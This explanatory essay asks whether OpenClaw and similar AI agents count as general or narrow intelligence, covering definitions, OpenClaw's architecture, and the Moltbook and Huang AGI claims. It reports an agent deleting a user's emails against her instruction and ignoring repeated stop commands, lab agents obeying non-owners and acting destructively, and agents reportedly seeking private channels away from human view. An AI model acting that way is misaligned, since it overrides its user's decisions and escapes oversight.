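# Are OpenClaw and other AI agents general or narrow intelligence?

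## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and what an AI agent is

OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, act on a person's computer and online accounts. Its spread in early 2026 revived an older question about whether such systems are artificial general intelligence (AGI) or still artificial narrow intelligence (ANI). AGI means AI that is competent across roughly the range of tasks people can do, while ANI means AI that is competent in only one task or domain.

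Informed people disagree about whether AI agents are narrow or general because the systems' abilities are uneven. A program can be broad and unreliable, or expert and unable to learn anything new, and the words "narrow" and "general" don't specify which of these properties should count. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the best models solve complex mathematical problems yet struggle with "some very dumb problems". This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. Whether someone calls a jagged model general probably depends on whether they count the kinds of problem it can take on or the blunders it makes. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026),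 a paper from Google DeepMind, attributes part of the confusion to a shortage of solid measurements, which also makes it harder for researchers to report progress and for policymakers to write rules.

### Where the two terms came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could upset the balance between military powers, and he wanted a name for machines that could replace people throughout a war economy. He defined them as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in almost any industrial or military operation where a human mind would otherwise be needed. His examples included running a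 mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be "conscious" or have any competence that their application does not require. Read literally, the definition might include a group of specialised machines that could do all the jobs between them.

The term "narrow" has a separate history. In a 1991 interview, which TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050* revisits, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil spoke of systems that emulate human intelligence "within a narrow domain". Goertzel (2007), the AI researcher who did much to popularize the term AGI, believed he had picked up "narrow AI" from one of Kurzweil's books.

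Goertzel explains in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* how the term came back into use. In about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI and had no good title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. He emailed some friends, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less, and he liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. The book came out in the mid-2000s. Goertzel was told about Gubrud's earlier use of the term only some years later.

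In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of that book, Pennachin and Goertzel recalled that the whole field had originally aimed at general intelligence. Most researchers had dropped that aim because it proved so hard, and by the time of writing it had something of the reputation of a perpetual motion machine. The chapter lists five abilities that a general system should have, including learning from its surroundings and teachers, and getting better at new types of problem as it meets them. Pennachin and Goertzel did not consider the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, to be general, because it solved a few simple puzzles by breaking them into sub-goals but learned nothing from doing so. Wang and Goertzel later described the goal of AGI research similarly, as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas.

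Nobody in this circle took "general" to mean unlimited. Goertzel placed AGI between narrow AI and certain mathematical designs for a totally general intelligence, which would need more computing power than the physical universe contains. He and Pennachin also thought human intelligence was "not all that general". For instance, most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract, but far better when the same problem is framed as a familiar social situation. So a list of things a system cannot do does not by itself prove that the system is narrow, since one could write such a list for any human.

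Kurzweil had been using "strong AI" for much the same idea as AGI, but Goertzel avoided the phrase for two reasons. Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed a rude name for a program that plays excellent chess. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, and "weak AI" for the view that a computer is only a tool for simulating one. Searle's distinction is about whether a machine has a mind, while "narrow" and "general" describe what it can do. A conscious chess program would confirm the strong AI thesis but still be narrow. A machine that did every clerk's and manager's job without any inner life would be general but wouldn't support the thesis. Popular references often conflate the two distinctions. For example, TechTarget's *What is narrow AI (weak AI)?* uses "narrow" and "weak" as synonyms.

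Most definitions of AGI, like Gubrud's, leave out consciousness. Pennachin and Goertzel are a partial exception. On their first page they ask for a program "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", but feelings are not among the five abilities. Most definitions do not require a body either, and those that do count physical work among the tasks. Pennachin and Goertzel also considered the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. They concluded that a program could have general intelligence without passing, since without a human-like body it could hardly talk convincingly about ageing or having the flu.

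### Clear cases and an awkward one

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of narrow AI. The history magazine Distillations describes it as "designed to do one thing". Goertzel contrasted it with an AGI, which he said should be able to watch examples of an unfamiliar game and work out the rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a more recent example of narrow AI. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and does so better than any human scientist, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*.

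High performance does not make a system general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a grading scale by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind that puts AlphaFold at the highest performance level and Deep Blue one level below, but classifies both as narrow. Musser describes pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as barely articulate but general.

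A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. It computes the prediction using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers show it a passage, compare its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjust the weights slightly to bring the prediction closer to the right answer. They repeat this over an enormous body of text, then train the model further to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

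An LLM is originally trained for one task, predicting text, and by that measure it is as specialised as Deep Blue. But the text includes contracts, proofs, recipes and computer code, and a network that predicts all of these well can also produce them on request. The same model can translate a letter and then find the fault in a spreadsheet formula, with no separate training for either job. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that calling such a model narrow because it "only does language" makes the idea of a single domain too broad to mean anything, while calling it general because it does many things with language erases the distinction between the two words. The book instead redefines narrowness by how much human set-up each new task needs, and concludes that the present general-looking models are mostly narrow.

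Official and popular usage adds to the confusion. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes European Commission guidance that calls a model "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. TechTarget lists chatbots under narrow AI. The same chatbot can therefore be general-purpose by the Commission's definition and narrow by TechTarget's, even if they agree about what it can do. The Commission's test doesn't compare a model's abilities with those of people, so a model can meet it and be nowhere near AGI.

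### Models, agents and frameworks

On its own, an LLM turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file or send a message. An agent is a model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and continues towards a goal. The ordinary software that makes this possible is called an agent framework, or harness.

Suppose someone asks an agent for the cheapest train to Vienna on Friday. The framework sends the request to the model with a description of the available tools. The model outputs text requesting a web search. The framework runs the search, adds the results to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model, which may then request another action, such as running a second search or opening a timetable. This continues until the model produces a final answer or the framework stops it. The model chooses the actions, while the framework executes them, enforces permissions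 and keeps records. Record-keeping matters because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of an agent. OpenAI emphasizes that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. Neither definition requires breadth, so an agent can be as narrow as Deep Blue. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes two earlier generations of agents. Symbolic agents followed fixed rules in closed environments. Reinforcement-learning agents, which improve by trial and error, became very effective at particular control tasks but needed large amounts of new data for each new one. Agents controlled by an LLM differ from both because they inherit whatever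 breadth the model has.

AutoGPT popularized the idea. According to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small games and software company, released it on 30 March 2023. A user typed in a goal, and the program had OpenAI's GPT-4 split it into smaller tasks and work through them, whereas a chatbot needed a new human prompt at every turn. The results were poor. A teaching page by VIPS attributes this to a bare loop that prompted GPT-4 again after each step, without real planning or any way to consolidate memory or recover from errors, so the agent often went in circles or pursued irrelevant sub-goals. Early GPT-4 also struggled to stay coherent over long stretches, a problem that changing the loop could not fix.

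A company formed around the project later in 2023. According to AI Engineer's directory, its current product lets users build workflows from ready-made blocks that connect AI models with outside services, scripts and conditional rules, while the original agent is still available as AutoGPT Classic. The directory listed about 186,900 GitHub stars for the project in August 2026, though stars indicate interest more than use. When a person lays out the workflow in advance, the model has fewer decisions to make and so fewer chances to stray from the task.

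### What the criteria measure

Definitions of AGI differ a good deal, but nearly all of them measure some mixture of four things: breadth, level, learning and autonomy.

Breadth is the number of kinds of task a system can do. A school caretaker who mends taps, fills in insurance forms and calms angry parents shows much more breadth at work than someone who only tunes pianos.

Level is how well the system does its tasks. Most adults can cook dinner but few could run a restaurant kitchen, so "human-level" cooking is unclear until we specify which humans we mean. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises their definition as requiring an AGI to match or exceed that adult's versatility and proficiency. An average level can also mislead when the system is jagged, because excellent results on some tasks hide failures on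 others.

Learning is how readily a system picks up something new. A pupil who has memorised ten years of past exam papers may score well but struggle when the syllabus changes. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have a similar problem. They measure skill, which a model can gain from enough training data without any general ability to reason. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people do and would learn better, which is roughly the reverse of an LLM.

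Autonomy is how little help the system needs along the way. Unlike the other three, it depends heavily on the framework and on what the user permits. For example, AutoGPT let GPT-4 keep working by itself, while the same model in a chat window waited for the user's next question.

Whether a system counts as general depends largely on how much weight a definition gives to breadth, level of performance, learning and autonomy. Gubrud's definition emphasizes breadth and level, while Wang and Goertzel's emphasizes breadth and learning, so a system could meet either one without meeting the other. Deep Blue performed at a high level but had almost no breadth, learning or autonomy. AutoGPT had autonomy and got its breadth from GPT-4, but its level of performance was too low for long tasks. OpenClaw also gives a model more autonomy as soon as someone installs it, but whether it adds breadth, level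 or learning depends on how the program works.

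## How OpenClaw works and where its competence comes from

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. In February he joined OpenAI and announced that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. Version 2.0 was released on 30 August 2026.

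OpenClaw has no built-in language model, so the user connects it to one, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the program's code and the traces it leaves on a disk, and describes it as "an orchestration layer" that uses LLMs for reasoning. A stronger claim is that the framework is only infrastructure, and that the model is responsible for everything clever an OpenClaw agent does. To test that claim, we need to know what the framework does before and after the model runs.

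### From message to reply

Suppose a user asks OpenClaw on Telegram to find last month's electricity bill in their email and save it in a folder. The message first reaches the gateway, a program that runs all the time on the user's computer or on a rented server. The gateway has an adapter for each messaging service that converts incoming messages into one standard format, so the rest of the system works the same way on Telegram, WhatsApp or Slack.

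The gateway then finds the message's session, which is a long-lived conversation with its own history. OpenClaw processes the messages in a session one at a time. Processing two at once could corrupt the session's record or lead to conflicting actions, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*.

Next, OpenClaw assembles the prompt, which is the text the model will receive. According to the *System prompt* page of OpenClaw's documentation, the prompt includes general instructions, guidance on the available tools and several text files from the agent's workspace folder. One file describes the agent's persona, another describes the user, and a third holds long-term memory. A user can change how the agent behaves by editing these files in any text editor, and Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* notes that this takes no compiling or deployment.

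Some of the general instructions in the prompt affect how capable the agent appears. One section instructs the model to continue until the task is done or blocked, recover from weak tool results and verify its work before finishing. Part of an agent's persistence therefore comes from OpenClaw's developers, who wrote that text, although the instruction only helps if the model can follow it. Another section reminds the model not to seek power or bypass oversight. The documentation calls this safety text advisory, meaning that a model can disregard it. Hard limits come from the gateway, which can block particular tools, run commands in an isolated environment or hold a risky command until the user approves it.

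The model receives the prompt and the conversation so far, which starts the usual loop of tool requests and results. For the electricity bill, the model might request a mailbox search for the supplier's name, then the attachment, then a command to save it. According to *ClawMobile* (Du, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the loop ends when the model replies with only text and no tool request. The gateway sends this reply to Telegram and keeps a transcript of the exchange, including tool calls. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives a default time limit of 48 hours per run, so an agent can keep working long after the user has sent a message.

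Tools let the model act, while skills explain how to carry out particular jobs. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, such as how to operate a certain smart-home system. The prompt contains only a short list with each skill's name, description and location, and the model opens the full instructions when it needs them. A skill is more like a manual than an added ability. It can save a capable model a lot of trial and error, but it doesn't help a model that cannot follow the instructions.

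OpenClaw can also start work without a message from the user. According to OpenClaw, a "heartbeat" prompts the model every 30 minutes by default to read and follow a checklist, which might include looking for urgent unread email. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code word, and OpenClaw discards the reply without showing it to the user.

OpenClaw's heartbeat timer can start a turn that produces an unexpected message, which can look like initiative. Fortune (2026) reports that Steinberger saw "magic" when agents did things he had not explicitly programmed, such as checking on his well-being after surgery. The heartbeat may well explain the timing, since its documentation mentions encouraging the model to check on the user during the day. It would not explain how the agent connected the check-in with the surgery. For that, the model needed some record of the operation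 and the ability to recognize why it mattered.

For larger jobs, the main agent can start sub-agents, which work in separate sessions and report back when they finish. Their prompts are shorter because, of the usual workspace files, they include only the standing instructions and the notes on tools, not the persona, the user's profile or the long-term memory. Gruber and Hilgert do not consider sub-agents independent, because they act under the main agent's authority. Sub-agents let OpenClaw divide up work, but each part still requires a model that can do it.

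### Memory files and compaction

The model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so an OpenClaw agent can carry information from one session to the next only as text. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says that the model remembers only what has been saved to disk and that "there is no hidden state". If a user mentions a peanut allergy in March and the agent writes it down, a session in June can begin with that fact in the prompt. Otherwise the June session starts without it, because the March conversation didn't change the model.

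One file holds the user's stable preferences, another holds lasting facts and decisions, and dated notes record what happened each day. OpenClaw loads the first two when a session starts, and the model can search the older notes by meaning as well as by exact words. A scheduled background process, which the project calls dreaming, selects useful material from the daily notes and moves it into the file of lasting facts and decisions.

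These files share the context window with everything else. In the version documented in May 2026, OpenClaw included at most 12,000 characters of any one workspace file in the prompt by default, so only part of a longer memory file appeared there, though the full file stayed on disk.

The conversation is a bigger problem, because every message and tool result makes it longer. When it approaches the limit of the context window, OpenClaw performs compaction. A model summarizes the older messages, and from then on the agent's model sees the summary instead of those messages. Recent messages stay unchanged. OpenClaw's *Compaction* gives the example of a model with a window of 1,000,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), for which compaction begins at 750,000. Before compaction starts, OpenClaw reminds the agent to save anything important to its memory files.

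The summary leaves things out, partly because the summarizing model receives at most 160,000 characters of conversation, or about 40,000 tokens. That would be roughly a twentieth of a session that had grown to 750,000 tokens. OpenClaw fills half of the 160,000 characters with the newest messages and reserves a quarter for the user's older messages, since those contain the requests and corrections. The rest goes to the oldest messages and to samples of what remains.

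In its default mode, the late-2026 version also checks whether the summary has kept pending requests and exact identifiers. If any are missing, the model tries again. If the retries also fail, OpenClaw uses the best summary it has so that the session can continue. According to the documentation, older details and pending requests may then disappear from the model's context. They remain in the transcript on disk, but are useful only if someone looks for them there.

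### A voice message in Marrakesh

Steinberger's favourite example of what his agent could do comes from before it was called OpenClaw. In his TED talk, as retold by Financial Express, he describes taking a simple WhatsApp bot he had built on a trip to Marrakesh, where he used it for directions, restaurants and translations. He had built support only for text and images, but at one point he realised he had sent it a voice message, and the agent answered it.

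He asked how it had done that. The agent explained that it had received a file in an unknown audio format and that the computer had no program for turning speech into text. So it had converted the file, sent it to OpenAI's online service with an access key, and received the text back within about nine seconds. Steinberger concluded that agents improvise where chatbots give up.

The model and the framework both contributed. The model supplied the knowledge that audio files can be converted and that OpenAI offers transcription, and it put the steps in a workable order. The framework delivered the file, ran the commands and gave the agent access to the key, but without the model it would have left the file unprocessed. In a chat window, the same model could only have described the steps for Steinberger to carry out himself.

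*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* measures narrowness by how much human set-up each new task needs. The task in this story needed none, which supports the case for generality by that criterion. But this is one anecdote from the program's creator, who learned the steps from the agent's own account. Language models sometimes describe their own work inaccurately, so a log of the commands would be better evidence. The individual steps were also ordinary programming jobs that probably appeared many times in the model's training data. Combining them in a situation nobody had planned for is impressive, but the agent did not have to learn an unfamiliar skill.

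The example has also become somewhat less convincing because the version of OpenClaw that freeCodeCamp describes transcribes voice notes before the model sees them. Someone who sends that version a voice message gets a sensible answer, as Steinberger did, but the agent hasn't improvised anything. The user can't tell from the reply alone whether the agent improvised. A demonstration of OpenClaw is therefore weak evidence about the model until we know which steps the programmers had already built.

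In another of Steinberger's stories, he put the agent in a public Discord chat, shut it down and went to bed. It started again, and he woke up to more than 800 messages. Financial Express writes that the agent "decided" to restart, but the article also mentions that he had designed it to be resilient. An ordinary routine that restarts a stopped program would produce the same result without any decision by a model.

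### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known failure of an OpenClaw agent happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She described it on X, and Willison (2026) reproduced her post on his blog on 23 February. She had asked the agent to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Instead, the agent began moving old emails to the trash in bulk, a step it described as the "nuclear option" in a comment in one of its commands.

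Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it, "like I was defusing a bomb", and ended the processes there.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete them.

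Yue blamed compaction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This is plausible because sorting email pulls a lot of text into a session, and a summary of it all can easily omit one sentence of caution from near the beginning. Her comparison is also informative because, as far as she described it, only the inbox was different. The agent's good behaviour on the small inbox depended on the whole conversation fitting into the context window.

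Yue's explanation leaves open whether the agent had standing instructions to be proactive, as another user on X suggested. She replied that she had already deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed one, and that she had not yet figured this part out.

Compaction also does not readily explain why the agent ignored messages she had sent only a minute earlier. The cause may have been how OpenClaw queues messages. Each messaging channel can be set to handle a new message in one of several ways, including interrupting the current run, steering it, or following up afterwards. If Yue's channel made new messages wait, the model would not have received the word "stop" until it had finished deleting. This is only a guess about her set-up, but a framework setting like this could make a model seem to ignore an instruction it would have followed.

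Configuring OpenClaw to require Yue's approval for each command that deleted email would probably have prevented the deletions, even after the agent lost her instruction. After the incident, the agent apologised, promised not to do it again and reported that it had saved the rule to its memory. This makes the rule more durable, because OpenClaw loads the memory file in later sessions. But the rule is still only text in a prompt, and the project's documentation recommends approval settings for hard limits because memory "does not enforce policy".

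The model is also partly at fault. Yue had asked for suggestions, and a careful assistant that was unsure of its instructions would have checked with her before trashing almost everything more than about a week old. An agent can evidently work a mailbox from the command line and still fail to remember not to throw things away, which any office temp could do. Gruber and Hilgert cite similar behaviour in laboratory experiments by Shapira and colleagues, where OpenClaw agents obeyed people who were not their owners and carried out destructive actions on the system.

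### Changing the model and keeping the framework

If OpenClaw is only infrastructure, replacing its model should change nearly everything about how well an agent performs. A user can replace the model by changing a setting, and the memory files, skills, tools and messaging accounts all stay in place.

If the user replaces a strong model with a weak one, the agent keeps all its permissions and nearly all its autonomy. It can still send email and run commands, and the heartbeat still wakes it every half hour. But it may choose the wrong tool, misread an error message or repeat a command that has just failed. The prompt still contains the instruction to recover from weak tool results, though a weak model may not know how. In the Marrakesh example, it might not have thought of converting the file.

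AutoGPT's poor results offer some evidence that an agent's competence depends on its underlying model, since they were partly due to GPT-4's limitations. OpenClaw uses a broadly similar loop but appeared when much better models were available. However, AutoGPT's framework was also worse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

Swapping the model in OpenClaw does not fully isolate the model's effect, because parts of the framework change with it. The developers adjust the prompt for different model families. GPT-5 models, for example, receive extra guidance on using tools with discipline, giving concise answers and verifying results. A model with a smaller context window also triggers compaction sooner, so the agent loses details from a long conversation earlier. If an agent does worse after a swap, the new model may be less capable, the prompt may suit it less well, or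 it may have less room for the conversation.

An OpenClaw agent may use more than one model. The user can assign a cheap model to the heartbeat, a second to write the summaries during compaction and a third to the conversation. If the summarizing model leaves out an instruction, the conversation model no longer receives it, so even a very capable main model could make the mistake that Yue described.

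### Changing the framework and keeping the model

Du and colleagues built ClawMobile, a version of OpenClaw for Android phones, and ran a small test comparing three agents on six everyday tasks. All three used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so differences in the results should come mainly from the software around the model.

The first agent was DroidRun, an existing framework that operates a phone through its screen by finding buttons and tapping them. The second was ClawMobile without DroidRun. It relied mainly on direct system commands, which are more predictable but do not cover everything an app can do. The third was the full ClawMobile, which used direct commands where it could and DroidRun when it had to work through the screen. Human graders scored how much of each task the agent completed, and every run had a limit of 600 seconds.

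| Task | DroidRun | ClawMobile without DroidRun | Full ClawMobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the dark theme | 100%, 26 s | 100%, 22 s | 100%, 21 s |
| Look up the gold price in Chrome | 73%, 26 s | 100%, 67 s | 100%, 67 s |
| Install an app from the Play Store | 33%, 29 s | 100%, 232 s | 100%, 117 s |
| Play a music video and skip any advertisement | 100%, 66 s | 80%, 600 s | 100%, 88 s |
| Open a music video and post a comment | 85%, 121 s | 50%, 600 s | 100%, 235 s |
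| Look up football results and summarise them in Notes | 73%, 60 s | 100%, 219 s | 100%, 145 s |

The average completion rate across the six tasks was about 77% for DroidRun, 88% for a reduced version of ClawMobile and 100% for the full version. But the full version took an average of 57.5 seconds longer than DroidRun.

DroidRun's mistakes on the football task show what ClawMobile's framework added. Sometimes DroidRun reported failure because Chrome was slow to open. Sometimes it tapped an old entry in the search history instead of the search box. In other runs it failed to create a note but concluded that it had succeeded. ClawMobile checks the phone's state after every action and moves on only when the expected change has happened. If Chrome is still loading, it waits or tries again. All three agents used GPT-5.2, but ClawMobile gave the model better information about what its actions had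 done.

The experiment is small, and Du and colleagues were testing their own system, so the perfect score shouldn't be taken too seriously. The setups also differed in other ways. For example, DroidRun ran on a computer connected to the phone by a cable, while ClawMobile ran on the phone itself. But the differences in performance are large, and the mistakes that explain them are easy to understand. The result fits a much more prominent one from September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on the same unfamiliar games in two harnesses.

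Even the loop inside OpenClaw is replaceable. *The Agent Loop*, an unsigned guide to the source code, describes the original loop as a wrapper around another developer's software library. OpenClaw can now hand the loop to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then applies its own rules for compaction and for retrying failed connections, while OpenClaw still supplies the messaging channels and most of the workspace files. Two OpenClaw users may therefore be using different models and different loops.

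### Which part could be general

Without a model, OpenClaw can receive, queue and save a message, but it cannot work out what the message means. The framework by itself is therefore not a candidate for general intelligence, and in this sense it is correct to call it infrastructure. Installing OpenClaw gives a model no new knowledge of law or chemistry, except what someone has written into a skill or what the agent can look up.

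An agent's competence depends on its framework as well as its model. When Du and colleagues ran the same model in different frameworks, the agent completed anywhere from a third of an app installation to all of it. Gruber and Hilgert conclude that the model, the environment and the changing context together determine which tools an agent uses, so the same request can lead to different actions.

Someone who favours the infrastructure view could answer that people also work better with a notebook and a calculator, and we still credit the person with the intelligence. That comparison is fair for the search tool or the calendar, but it fits compaction less well, because compaction can remove instructions from the model's input entirely. Using a notebook doesn't make its owner forget instructions. The framework does part of the work that memory and attention do in a person, and it seems to have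 done it badly in Yue's case.

Whether to assess the model alone or the model combined with OpenClaw depends on the criterion. Breadth comes mostly from the model, so someone who cares only about how many subjects a system can reason about could test the model in a chat window. Autonomy depends on the combination, because a model that only produces text cannot finish a job on its own. Level of performance also depends on the combination when a task involves acting over time. For example, only a model with a framework around it could attempt the industrial and military operations in Gubrud's definition.

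Judging the model and framework together creates another problem, because a framework can contain a lot of human work on one kind of task. ClawMobile succeeded partly because its designers built controls specifically for Android phones. If engineers had to do the same for spreadsheets, then laboratory equipment, then tax returns, they would end up with a large collection of specialised systems that share a model. That collection might still count as general if generality means breadth, but not if it means needing little set-up for a new task. The Marrakesh agent is better evidence of generality in the second sense, since it apparently handled a new kind of input with general-purpose tools and no preparation.

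The most reasonable thing to judge as general or narrow is therefore the combination of a specific model, framework, tools and permissions. "OpenClaw" names only the framework, so the claim that OpenClaw is or is not AGI is incomplete until someone specifies the model, tools and permissions.

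## The dispute over whether OpenClaw is AGI

People arguing publicly over whether OpenClaw is AGI mostly ignored which model it was running. The argument began in late January 2026 with Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht set up for OpenClaw agents, with humans invited to watch. Transformer's *Moltbook isn't an AI zoo. It's an unsecured AI biolab* quotes him saying that he "didn't write one line of code" for it, because AI built the site from his design. *Agents Unleashed*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that users had sent more than a million agents there by the end of the first week.

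The agents appeared to complain about their owners, start a religion called Crustafarianism and look for ways to talk in private. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of AI claims, quotes Andrej Karpathy calling this "takeoff-adjacent", where takeoff means a runaway acceleration in what AI can do. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", according to AFP's *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent tool's creator* (2026). Some press coverage likened the site to the arrival of AGI.

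### How much of Moltbook was human-made

*Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, explains that an agent began using the network after its owner installed a skill, which told the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat. Every 30 minutes the agent then fetched a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and followed them, which might mean reading the feed, commenting or writing a post. The instructions included the advice to "be the friend who shows up". Much of the agents' apparent sociability therefore came from text that the site supplied. A human also had to verify each agent by email and with a post on X.

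People wrote some of the most famous Moltbook posts. One, which Karpathy shared, called for private spaces where humans couldn't watch the bots. MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026). Santiago Cortes writes in *AI Is Nothing Without Its Theatre* that the viral screenshots of agents inventing languages and religions were easy to trace to people with AI businesses to promote. She also cites security researchers who counted about 17,000 human operators. Moltbook claimed on its homepage to have more than 1.5 million agents, so if both figures are right, each operator had nearly 90 on average.

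Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes MIT Technology Review's verdict that even the bot-written posts were "more puppetry than autonomy". The same article quotes Cobus Greyling, whose firm develops agents for businesses, saying that nothing happened on Moltbook without explicit human direction. That claim is too strong, because an owner could decide to have an agent take part, install the skill and forget about it, and the agent would still post for weeks on subjects the owner never chose.

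*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate autonomous activity from human-prompted activity by timing. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who prompts it by hand will do so at irregular times. The study divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 29, 30 and 31 minutes give about 0.03, while gaps of five minutes, ten minutes and eight hours give a value well above 1. The study classes accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-prompted. Its main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown.

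Timing shows when an agent acted without being asked, but not who decided what it would post. As the study acknowledges, an owner can tell an agent to post advertisements at every heartbeat, and the account will look autonomous. Very heavy posting is also hard to interpret. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. No person could type at that rate for two weeks, but the account also made about nine posts for every scheduled Moltbook visit, so it may have run on a purpose-built script. The study did not verify that the accounts it examined were non-human.

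Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* that a more useful test is whether the posts have real causes and effects. If an agent complains that its owner makes it work on a cryptocurrency site, the test is whether the site exists and the agent has been working on it. A true complaint would at least show that the agent was reporting on its own work, while a false one would be fiction in the style of the many Reddit posts that language models are trained on.

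Even if agents had written every word, Moltbook would be weak evidence of AGI. *Agents Unleashed* points out that the messages differ little from what language models have produced since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. A forum also doesn't test how well an agent performs or whether it can learn, since nobody grades the posts and an agent can take part indefinitely without acquiring a skill.

In *OpenClaw & The Great Hiring Hiatus*, the investor Jason Calacanis declared that AGI was here but not yet implemented, and reported that his 20-person firm had handed about 20% of its tasks to OpenClaw in 20 days. One agent researched how to make better video thumbnails every Saturday at noon. This evidence is more relevant because it involves real work for an employer who cares about the result. But the figure is his own estimate, and people had written skills for some of the jobs. Humans also still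 did about 80% of the work at this one small media and investment firm, so the agents were far from covering the range of tasks people can do.

### Huang's billion-dollar company

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the most widely quoted claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026. When he declared in September that AGI had arrived, he gave no definition, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes. He made the March claim in response to a definition, so readers can check whether the claim follows from it.

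In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman defined AGI to Huang as an AI system "able to essentially do your job", a definition he admitted was perhaps "ridiculous". He meant a system that could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. It would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them and manage a team of agents and humans. When Fridman asked whether that was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away, Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

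The official transcript calls the agent they discussed "Open-Claude", but this is a mishearing. Lockwood's *From Jensen Huang* has "OpenClaw" in its transcription of Huang's part of the exchange.

When Fridman asked whether such a system could run a company, Huang said it was "possible", because Fridman had said a billion dollars and "didn't say forever". He imagined an agent creating a little app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use before it went out of business. He said most websites of the internet boom were no more sophisticated than what OpenClaw could now generate. He also said he would not be surprised if a digital influencer or a virtual pet became an instant success and died away after a couple of months. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

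Huang's conclusion does not follow even on Fridman's definition. Fridman asked for a system that can build and run a company, and Huang described one that might succeed by luck. Suppose each agent had one chance in 100,000 of producing a hit app, and 100,000 agents tried independently. The chance of at least one hit would be about 63%, but the successful agent would have no more business ability than the others. Huang also said that people in China were sending their agents out to look for jobs and make money, but he did not point to a company that an agent had built.

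His example also leaves out most of the work that Fridman listed. An app that spreads by itself and closes within months needs little selling, almost no management and no growth after the first burst. The billion dollars is also doubtful. The app would need two billion customers paying 50 cents each, which is about a quarter of the people on Earth, and investors would not value a company that was about to close as if its income would continue.

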